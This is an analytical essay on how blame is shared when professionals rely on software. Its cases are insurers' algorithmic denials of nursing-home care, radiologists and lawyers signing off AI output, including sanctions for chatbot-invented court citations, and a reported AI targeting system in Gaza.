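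The case manager with the patient in his 80s had 27 people on her list. Suppose that their predicted stays also averaged 17 days, for a total of 459. The 2022 target would have allowed about 13 extra days across the whole list, and the 2023 target only four. If one patient needed another week of intravenous antibiotics, she would miss the 2023 target unless another patient left early. The 2023 total also included patients who went home early or soon returned to hospital, so a patient whose condition collapsed in the first week and who went back to hospital would help her meet the target.

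The length-of-stay target gives a reviewer a reason to follow the software even if nobody orders her to. She can ask for more time for any patient, but each request uses up part of an allowance that her other patients may need, and former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing its performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on the size of her caseload.

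NaviHealth replied that the 1 percent target was one of several measures, that it drew on company-wide data, and that supervisors did not apply it to any individual patient's care. But a case manager can reduce the total length of stay only by getting individual patients to leave sooner.

Other instructions made the prediction the default, so anyone who disagreed had to argue against it. One training document told case managers how to answer a nurse who thought a patient was unsafe to leave. They were to explain that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients across the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair if the case manager can act on the answer, but even a good answer leaves the case manager with four days to share among 27 people.

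The target also makes it harder to find out whether the predictions are sound. Most patients can't afford to stay long after their insurer stops paying. If payment stops on the predicted day, they will tend to leave at about that time, and the prediction will look accurate even if they needed two more weeks. NaviHealth has published no study of how well nH Predict performs in practice.

The targets applied about three years after Walter's denial, when NaviHealth had a different owner, so they cannot explain what happened to her. Ross and Herman found them only in documents about case managers, and no comparable target is known for the physicians who sign the denials.

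### Do the physicians decide?

NaviHealth says that nH Predict "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the help a patient may need. UnitedHealth says that medical directors make every adverse decision, using Medicare's criteria. Several former employees agreed that the tool was useful for understanding patients, and one supported its use because it aimed to get people home sooner, where they usually want to be and where infections are less likely. Nursing homes had also profited for decades from keeping patients longer than necessary, so there was waste to reduce.

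The company claims that a physician signs each denial, which Ross and Herman also report, and that the physician decides independently of the prediction, which is much harder to establish. In 2021, staff complained that physicians were refusing care to patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, although case managers had clearly recommended that they stay. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said that it trains physicians to read all of a patient's documents and that it was not aware of the complaints. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, found NaviHealth's physicians adversarial and poorly informed about his patients, but said he often persuaded them to approve his requests. He was asking them to admit patients rather than extend their stays, but his success suggests that at least some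 of the physicians could change their minds.

An obvious test of whether physicians defer to the software is how often they override it by approving care beyond the predicted date, but NaviHealth has not published that rate. A rate close to zero could mean that physicians defer, or that hard cases rarely reach them because case managers with a target to meet don't send them on. It would therefore not prove deference, just as the care planner's few changes did not prove that she hardly checks anything. A high rate would be better evidence for the company because it would show that physicians are not bound by the prediction, though they could still be departing from it in the wrong cases.

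The documents contain something close to an override rate. One presentation shows that a group of case managers met the 1 percent target in the early months of 2023 and exceeded it in the summer. Total stays were therefore very close to the total predicted. But this doesn't prove that individual patients left on the predicted day, because a patient who stays ten days longer than predicted and another who leaves ten days early cancel out in the total.

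Comparing the months before and after NaviHealth tightened the target would be more revealing. A change in a case manager's performance goal gives a physician who decides on medical grounds no reason to stop payment closer to the predicted date. If denials did move closer to that date, and neither the patients nor the software had changed, the target would be the most likely explanation. It would also help to look only at patients whose therapists had written that they were not ready to leave, since an independent reviewer should disagree with the software most often in these cases.

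### Time per case, and Cigna's bulk denials

A very short review time can show that a case wasn't properly reviewed, but even half an hour doesn't prove that it was, because a physician can spend that time looking for reasons to support a decision she has already made. No figures have emerged for how long NaviHealth's physicians spend on each case. For case managers, the only figures are caseloads. The case manager with 27 patients had 40 during one recent week. She said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

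At Cigna, another large insurer, the main evidence was how quickly doctors denied claims. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's software compared each claim with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When they didn't match, company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine claims and denied nobody care, because the review came after treatment. That does reduce the harm, although a patient can still get a bill she didn't expect, and 1.2 seconds is still too short to exercise medical judgment. On this account, Cigna's doctors fell so far short of the time condition that their independence hardly matters. NaviHealth's case managers met and telephoned their patients and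 often knew them well, so the evidence of a problem there came from a performance document rather than from review times.

A tool can also save reviewers time without making them less careful. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, tested a tool that pointed reviewers to the important evidence in a request, and found that it saved six to ten minutes per review, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Reviewers might otherwise have spent that time searching through a long file. In tests of another tool, reviewers worked faster and also refused more requests. According to the company's meeting minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. This could be true, but one would expect the company to record that explanation either way, and only a second review of the same files could settle the question.

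### What refusals and appeals can prove

The subcommittee's staff examined more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Their findings concern prior authorization, in which the insurer must approve care before it begins. In 2019, UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7 percent of requests for post-acute care, meaning care in a facility after a hospital stay. By 2022, it was refusing 22.7 percent, while its refusal rate for all types of care had risen only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. The rate for nursing home requests rose from 1.4 to 12.6 percent, and 2022 was the first full year in which NaviHealth handled those requests for the company.

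The figures count patients the company refused to admit, and Walter was already in the nursing home when her payment stopped, though the timing is suspicious. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that nH Predict did not decide admissions, but a current and a former employee told STAT that NaviHealth had used it to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. The subcommittee warned that nurses and doctors might face pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations, but it did not find that software had issued the denials. It called the data troubling whether they reflected predictive technology or human discretion.

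NaviHealth may have refused many requests even without the software. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, in Becker's Payer Issues, reports that in June 2024 NaviHealth refused 73 percent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 percent for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. UnitedHealth has told a court that NaviHealth doesn't use nH Predict in either setting. So a high refusal rate can't by itself show that an algorithm has displaced a physician, though refusing more than two thirds of requests without the algorithm would still reflect badly on the company.

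Reversals on appeal seem to be the best evidence, because somebody has considered the case again. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. NaviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to a nursing home and refused 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the NaviHealth refusals that patients appealed. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of the nursing home refusals that its members appealed.

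Across all 19 insurers, patients appealed 18 percent of refusals and won 95 percent of those appeals, so about 17 of every 100 refusals were overturned. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least that many refusals were wrong. Nobody knows how many of the 82 that patients did not appeal were also wrong. They may have been better decisions, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, or the patients may have been too ill to appeal.

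Even a successful appeal does not prove that the reviewer was careless. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says that many refusals result from missing or incorrect paperwork. If so, one physician could reasonably refuse a request and another could reasonably approve it once the right documents arrived. The inspector general's investigators accept that they cannot tell from their data which refusals were inappropriate. But if paperwork explains a 99.7 percent reversal rate, the insurer is refusing care to sick people when it could call the hospital for the missing documents.

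A falling reversal rate would be just as hard to interpret. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to find cases likely to be appealed. Its stated goal was to make the correct decision earlier. If the company took more care only with the patients most likely to appeal, it would lose fewer appeals without making better decisions for anyone else.

Winning an appeal may achieve little for patients already in a nursing home. A former case manager told Ross and Herman that a supervisor instructed her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. She said another denial nearly always followed. NaviHealth said a second denial can have good reasons, for example that a patient's home now has the ramp he needed, or that the company disagrees with the contractor. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from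 brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost a third a few days after the second. A table of appeals would show his case as two reversals and one correct denial. He went home with a fever, did not recognize his wife the next morning, and spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that it used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse care. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith, because UnitedHealth's coverage documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

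A human decision is therefore part of what the plaintiffs say they paid for. They have to prove that the company promised one and did not provide it, but not that nH Predict is inaccurate or that denials like Walter's are medically wrong. If they succeed, other organisations that reassure people by saying "a person makes every decision" may have to be able to show that this is true.

A 9 March *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence that would settle the matter. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the case managers and medical directors who make recommendations about such care. These could show whether the physicians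 had targets too. But the company can withhold the tool's source code, rules and underlying data, so the case may establish how employees used the predictions but not how good they were.

The court has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can block claims for damages that would in effect alter a price filed with a regulator. The court granted the request on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court has yet to rule on whether the case can go ahead as a class action for everyone affected.

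### Who answers for a denial?

| Party | Part in the denial | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | None until the notice arrives | Pays for the care or goes without it while the appeal runs |
| Case manager | Runs the software and recommends more care or a denial | Her job may depend partly on the target |
| Medical director | Signs the denial | Carries the formal responsibility for it |
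| Insurer that hires NaviHealth | Chooses the contractor and stops the payments | Saves the cost of the care unless an appeal succeeds |
| NaviHealth and UnitedHealth | Own the software, set the targets and employ the reviewers | Profit from shorter stays, and now face a lawsuit |

The sums at stake for the insurer and for a patient are very unequal. A 2022 paper co-written by the executive in charge of NaviHealth reported average savings of more than 20 percent per episode of care, and Ross and Herman estimated that UnitedHealth saves several hundred million dollars a year. Dolores Millam had a broken leg that could not bear weight, and staff had to move her with a hoist. She owed nearly $40,000 by the time a judge ruled that UnitedHealthcare should have paid. She had help from a free legal service and from a daughter who made about 100 phone calls.

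Case managers were in the best position to know that a patient wasn't ready to leave, but they could only make recommendations, they had too many patients, and their employer could penalise them for disagreeing with the software. A case manager who recommended a denial she believed was mistaken acted wrongly, but she had a strong excuse. Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger, which was close to the truth. She lost her job partly for letting people stay too long.

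The physicians are harder to excuse. They had the power to approve more care, and nobody has produced evidence of a target that would have punished them for using it. Prashant Vaishnava, a former medical director at another such firm, told Ross and Herman that a reviewer is responsible for everything in the file, whether it runs to two pages or 300. The physician who cited the 16.6-day estimate in Walter's case either missed notes that contradicted it or read them and still thought Walter had recovered. Either would deserve criticism, unless the physician had too many files for anyone to read properly. It is impossible to say how much criticism without knowing the caseload.

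UnitedHealth's managers meet all four conditions for the policies they set after 2020. Their staff had complained, appeals were rising, and they had years to change the target. In November 2023, after STAT's reports and with federal audits approaching, NaviHealth told its staff to stop following a separate set of strict rules on admissions and to use more discretion. That single instruction from managers gave reviewers back some of their independence. NaviHealth said the change followed an internal review and had nothing to do with the scrutiny.

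So the reviewers were not blamed as Vasquez was. Elish's crumple zone requires an operator whom the public can identify, and the physician who turned Walter down remains anonymous. STAT blamed the algorithm and the company, and the named defendants in *Lokken* are three companies. Inside the system, though, everyone could hold someone else responsible. Case managers referred families to the physicians, the company said that physicians made the decisions, and a physician could rely on a file and a recommendation prepared by someone else. One former employee described herself to Ross and Herman as "part of this gear that's turning".

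This is the problem of many hands, and UnitedHealth has used it as an argument in court. It objected to identifying everyone involved in issuing denial notices, saying there were thousands of them. With so many people involved, each may be responsible for only a small part of the harm. But Kutz's point about the bomber pilots applies more easily here than to the bank, because these employees shared the aim of getting patients out by the predicted date. Only a few people can have chosen that aim. The court refused to let UnitedHealth name only the physicians who had reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims, and also ordered it to identify the members of the internal board that reviews its use of AI.

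## Doctors and lawyers who sign off AI output

Radiologists sign their scan reports and lawyers sign their court briefs, so they can be identified by anyone they harm, unlike the physicians who review insurance claims. They remain formally responsible for what they sign, even if software helped produce it. A lawyer who doubts that a case exists can look it up, but a radiologist who doubts the software may have only the same scan to consult. Comparing the two helps show when it is fair to blame the person who signed.

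### How jurors judge a radiologist

AI systems increasingly examine the same X-rays, CT scans and other medical images as radiologists and flag possible abnormalities. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how jurors might treat a radiologist who misses something. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two hypothetical lawsuits and decided whether the radiologist was liable. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other had missed a chest abnormality in a patient who died after a delay in treatment.

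Each participant read one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used an AI system that either also missed the abnormality or found it. Some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes. The results for the brain bleed were as follows.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
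| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI is "magic and gets everything perfect", so learning that it makes errors makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why telling people the error rate also helped the radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed and she had agreed with it.

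An example with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the AI flags 45 of them along with 95 of the 950 normal scans. Only 45 of its 140 flags are correct, or about a third, so a good radiologist has to overrule it often. Of the 860 scans it clears, only five contain a bleed, or about one in 170. This proportion is the false omission rate, the statistic participants were given in the version where the AI missed the bleed. If the rate is low, a radiologist who agrees that a scan is clear has good evidence for her reading, and jurors may also infer that a bleed missed by both of them was hard to see.

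Jurors are right to give a correct AI flag some weight, because it gave the radiologist a reason to look again. How much blame it adds depends on how many false alarms she has to check, and jurors can't judge that without the AI's error rates. Hindsight also makes their task harder. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review article, quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once somebody points out an abnormality, lay jurors can see it for themselves and are reluctant to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

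A correct flag from the AI probably strengthens the hindsight effect that *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes, because the flag proves that the abnormality was detectable at the time.

In a follow-up experiment, Bernstein's group varied how many times a radiologist looked at a brain scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a scan that the AI had correctly flagged, and whose patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient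 when the radiologist had looked once, and 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) when she had looked twice.

The experiment can't show whether jurors cared that the radiologist looked twice or that she formed a view before seeing the AI's. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single look may seem like passive deference to the AI, but the radiologist in the story had overruled the AI. Jurors more likely thought that two looks were more careful than one.

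Looking first without the AI may also protect patients. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, radiologists missed 2.7 percent of abnormalities when they worked without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7 and 33.0 percent. They were trained and had full authority to disagree with the AI, so a radiologist can lose some independence without any pressure from a manager. Reading each X-ray first without the AI and then with it may take longer, and a hospital that wants this has to allow the time.

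### The double bind

A doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, attributes this double bind to a period of transition. Courts judge negligence against customary practice, and there is no settled custom on whether doctors should use these tools. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* adds that once a tool becomes standard, a doctor might be negligent for not using it.

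Doctors have always faced both risks when they ask a colleague for advice. Software makes the problem worse if it pushes them towards agreement. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, says that disagreeing with AI is too risky, because it will count against a radiologist who turns out to be wrong. The radiologist's safest course is to act on every flag, and some patients then undergo follow-up tests they don't need.

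Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, compared the two risks directly. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dosage or an unusual one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The average ratings from 1,202 Americans were:

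| Dosage the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dosage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Whichever dosage the doctor gave, the AI's agreement was worth about 0.4 points. Accepting and rejecting unusual advice came out about equal, because a doctor who rejected it lost the AI's support but had standard practice on her side. The result matches an earlier experiment with 2,000 Americans by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

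German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians. They too considered it less reasonable to reject standard advice (5.31) than to accept it (6.03), and rated accepting and rejecting unusual advice as about equally reasonable. The researchers conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. But the results are less reassuring for patients, because a doctor who wants to avoid blame has some reason to follow standard-looking advice even when she doubts it, which is when patients need her to speak up.

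### Liability sinks

Juries are only part of the problem, because somebody first has to decide whom to sue. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes software that recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. The doctor can accept the recommendation or replace it with her own decision. She may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment. National Health Service (NHS) guidance in England nevertheless requires a professional to make the final decision, and warns that she may be legally accountable for it. She absorbs liability for advice whose workings she can't inspect, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine.

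The idea resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Lawton and colleagues add a legal explanation of why the doctor is the easiest target. A patient who sues the software company has to prove a defect in an opaque product, which is difficult and expensive. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. Her employer normally pays, so the patient can expect to collect, but the employer is liable only if the doctor herself is found at fault. She therefore bears the blame more than the financial cost. Doctors involved in such incidents can suffer depression, anxiety or worse.

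So far there is little evidence of how often this happens. HSJ (2026), a British health-service journal, reported that the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. The regulator closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The liability sink is still mostly a prediction, and it would be hard to confirm because most malpractice cases settle in private.

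Lawton and colleagues would redesign the software to show the likely results of each treatment, which the doctor and patient could then discuss. They think a doctor could more comfortably accept liability for a decision she understood and made herself. But Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) point out in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* that probabilities from an opaque system can steer a doctor almost as much as a recommendation can. The redesign would help most if the doctor could test the predictions.

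### Can a doctor hand her duty to the vendor?

Medical regulators say that a doctor owes her patient the same duty whatever tools she uses. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy of the federation of American state medical boards, holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI. She must be able to justify following the AI's advice or departing from it, even when the outcome is good.

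The case for this rule is strong. The patient consulted a doctor and has usually never dealt with the software company. Somebody has to consider her whole situation, including anything she told the doctor that was never entered into the software. If the doctor could pass that duty to a vendor, nobody who had met the patient would have to consider whether the advice suited her.

Smith and colleagues consider a stronger version of the reply, in which the doctor's job includes finding errors in any advice, so she must answer for the ones she misses. They object that hospitals buy such software because it can process more information than she can. If she disagrees with its advice, she may have found a mistake or overlooked information the software used. She could ask a colleague to explain his reasoning, but often cannot get an explanation from the software. She may also not be free to ignore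 the software's advice if her hospital, insurer and patient all expect her to use the software. Smith and colleagues therefore argue that developers should share the moral responsibility, because they chose to influence medical decisions and could foresee that errors would harm patients.

The regulators are right about the duty, which is a matter of role responsibility, but a doctor doesn't necessarily deserve blame for every error she fails to catch. The FSMB also expects her to offer a reasonable interpretation of how even a "black box" system reached its output, which may be more than anyone can honestly provide. Britain's GMC takes a fairer position. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* makes doctors responsible for the decisions they take with AI, while those who created, tested or updated the technology remain responsible for that work.

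### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who sign off AI output have a much weaker defence. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two lawyers submitted court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer did the research, and the other signed the papers without checking it. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. In a post about the list, which has the same name, the programmer Simon Willison recalled hoping that the first well-publicised incident would "inoculate" other lawyers. But the list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*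 (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal software vendor.

These totals include people who represented themselves, and they depend partly on how hard courts look for invented citations and on which cases readers report to Charlotin. They can't be used to work out what share of lawyers file such citations, but they do show that three years of embarrassing publicity have not stopped the practice.

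Penalties for a first offence are often modest. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. In New York, Tricia Lindsay had to pay $2,500 for two briefs with invented citations. She told the court that she checks citations by hand, but the judge replied that a manual check would "instantly" have exposed the fakes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026).

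Lawyers who keep filing AI errors after a court catches them fare much worse. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* describes a lawyer at one of the largest American firms who lost a motion because of misrepresented cases, then asked the court to reconsider in a filing with even more invented citations. The court withdrew her permission to appear in the case, and her firm paid over $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees. A federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience resigned after filing a brief with fabricated quotations.

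In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist, and the lawyer filed more invented citations after the court challenged him. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the whole case. The court later awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs against the lawyer, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The client, the affected person here, suffered more from the lawyer's carelessness than the opponent did.

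### Supervisors who did not write the text

Under Rule 11 of the American federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it, and she can't delegate that duty. In a case involving LiveVideo, a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One filing still contained a chatbot's offer of a "more coherent version of the text". Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) explains that the court first penalised him for abandoning his duties and for the suit's improper purpose, and treated the traces of AI as evidence that he had not supervised the work. In June 2026 the court imposed further sanctions over later filings that cited invented cases.

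That lawyer did not try to supervise. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a harder case from Illinois. A partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to write part of a brief. She said she had known other partners, including the lead counsel, would review it. The lead counsel said he didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. He called the problem one bad citation out of 58, but the opposing lawyers found fourteen places where a cited case did not support the claim. In December 2025 the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and an individual lawyer to pay $10,000.

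A senior lawyer can't reread everything that experienced colleagues give him, and he can reasonably trust a partner to have read the cases she cites. He is less to blame than she is, but he could have asked in a few seconds who had checked the citations. Because no one was assigned to check them, each reviewer could assume that another had done it. It makes sense for the firm to pay most of the penalty for this kind of failure, because the firm decides how its lawyers divide the work.

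### Do lawyers meet the four conditions?

Lawyers who file invented citations usually meet all four conditions. Since 2023 they have had ample warning that chatbots invent cases. The Illinois partner claimed she didn't know they could, yet she had published on the dangers of unverified AI, and another court had sanctioned her for at least twelve invalid citations. A lawyer can delete any citation, and nobody requires her to trust a chatbot. She also normally has time to check them. If it takes a minute to find out whether a case exists, she can check 60 in an hour.

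Checking that each case supports the argument takes longer, because a lawyer has to read it. At ten minutes a case, 60 citations would take ten hours, possibly more time than the AI saved. In *Flycatcher*, the court held that the lawyer would have broken Rule 11 by citing cases he hadn't read, even if it had accepted his whole explanation.

Workload is the most sympathetic excuse. In South Carolina, a lawyer who practised alone and was rushing to finish a motion over a weekend asked Microsoft's Copilot for supporting cases and pasted them in. The court accepted his remorse and ordered training but no fine. His hurry explains the mistake but doesn't excuse it, because a lawyer short of time can cite only the cases she has read. A junior lawyer whose supervisor demands a long brief by morning has a better excuse, and much of the blame then belongs to the supervisor.

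A firm's policy can also shift some responsibility to the firm. The Illinois firm once required its leaders and IT department to approve the use of AI in briefs, but later required only that lawyers "meticulously review" the output. Kroll and colleagues list symbolic compliance and a permanent culture of rush among the hazards that organisations overlook. A rule like this is symbolic if the firm doesn't give lawyers time for the review or check that they did it. The firm is then at fault for a weak safeguard, but the lawyer still knew she was supposed to review the output.

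Lawyers have a better excuse for trusting a specialised research tool than for trusting a chatbot, because vendors may present these tools as safer, which gives a lawyer who believes them less reason to be suspicious. The tools retrieve real legal documents before they write an answer, but Varun Magesh and others reported in a 2025 article that they still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent (cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). The products may have improved since. A vendor that misled a lawyer should share the blame, but she still had to read the cases, as she would have if a human assistant had found them.

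### The cost of checking

It is fairer to blame someone for missing an error if she could have found it with little effort, expense or harm. A lawyer who looks up a citation gets a definite answer, and if the case is real she has lost a minute. A radiologist who looks again at a flagged scan may still be unsure. If she orders more tests and the flag was false, the patient goes through anxiety and discomfort, and somebody has to pay for the tests.

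The lawyer's answer is definite because the court's published decision is independent of what the chatbot wrote about it. She loses this advantage if she asks AI to check, as the Louisiana lawyer did. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. A radiologist's scan is also independent of the AI's opinion, but she may be misreading it. A colleague's opinion or another scan could help, if the patient can wait.

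Lawyers usually have more control over the pace of their work. They can cite fewer cases or ask a court for more time, whereas a hospital radiologist can't decide how many stroke patients arrive that night. The GMC's *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* reports that 41 percent of British doctors surveyed found it difficult to provide the level of care they would like. The survey doesn't show how many lacked time to check AI output. New software won't give doctors that time if their employers use the time it saves to have them see more patients.

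A lawyer normally deserves blame for an invented citation. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's flag for a bleed deserves blame if she didn't look, or if a competent colleague with the same scan and the same few minutes would have seen the bleed. She doesn't deserve blame merely because the AI turned out to be right.

How easily a professional can check AI output depends more on the task than on the profession. Doctors now use AI to write up their notes, and the FSMB expects them to review the result. If the notes record an allergy that the patient never mentioned, the doctor who was in the room can correct them as easily as a lawyer can look up a case. A lawyer who uses AI to pick out the relevant emails from a million is closer to the radiologist. She can check a sample of the emails the software rejected, and deserves blame if she doesn't. But if that sample contains no relevant emails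 and the software still missed an important one, she could have found it only by reading the rest.

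## Officers who approve targets proposed by software

An intelligence officer who approves targets for air strikes can be in much the same position as a radiologist. Software flags a person, and the officer has to decide whether the flag is right, often with little to check it against. If the officer wrongly approves the target, the strike can kill that person and everyone else in the house.

The best-known example is Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, gave the first detailed account of it. The article relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI targeting during the war.

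### What the officers say they checked

According to these officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for them in surveillance data on the rest of the population. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior.

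In earlier wars, the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers cross-checked the evidence against each one. After 7 October, it allowed such strikes on every member of Hamas's military wing, which was far too many people for officers to check in this way. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists.

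From then on, the officers said, they did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had marked someone. For a junior target they checked only that he was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women, and listening to a recording of the target's voice was enough to confirm this. B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike still depended on an estimate of civilian deaths. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when the target came home.

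At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Another officer defended the speed by saying that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target", but the army could have spent more than 20 seconds on each name without returning to the old process. At an hour each, about 230 analysts could have gone through the list in four weeks, though the army may not have had that many to spare, and an hour may be too little for a proper investigation.

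If one in ten of the people marked had no affiliation with Hamas, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 such people. A random sample of several hundred can estimate the error rate to within a few percentage points, as long as the system stays the same. But B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran short of targets. A lower threshold normally lets in more mistakes, so the error rate may have risen above 10 percent. B. also said that Lavender at times marked police and civil defence workers.

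The check on the target's sex could not catch most of these mistakes. B. said they usually happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man, and any of them would have passed the check.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*. It said it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. According to the IDF, information systems only help analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own, stricter rules. Members of an organised armed group and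 people who take a direct part in hostilities are lawful targets, and the IDF said its policy on this did not change during the war.

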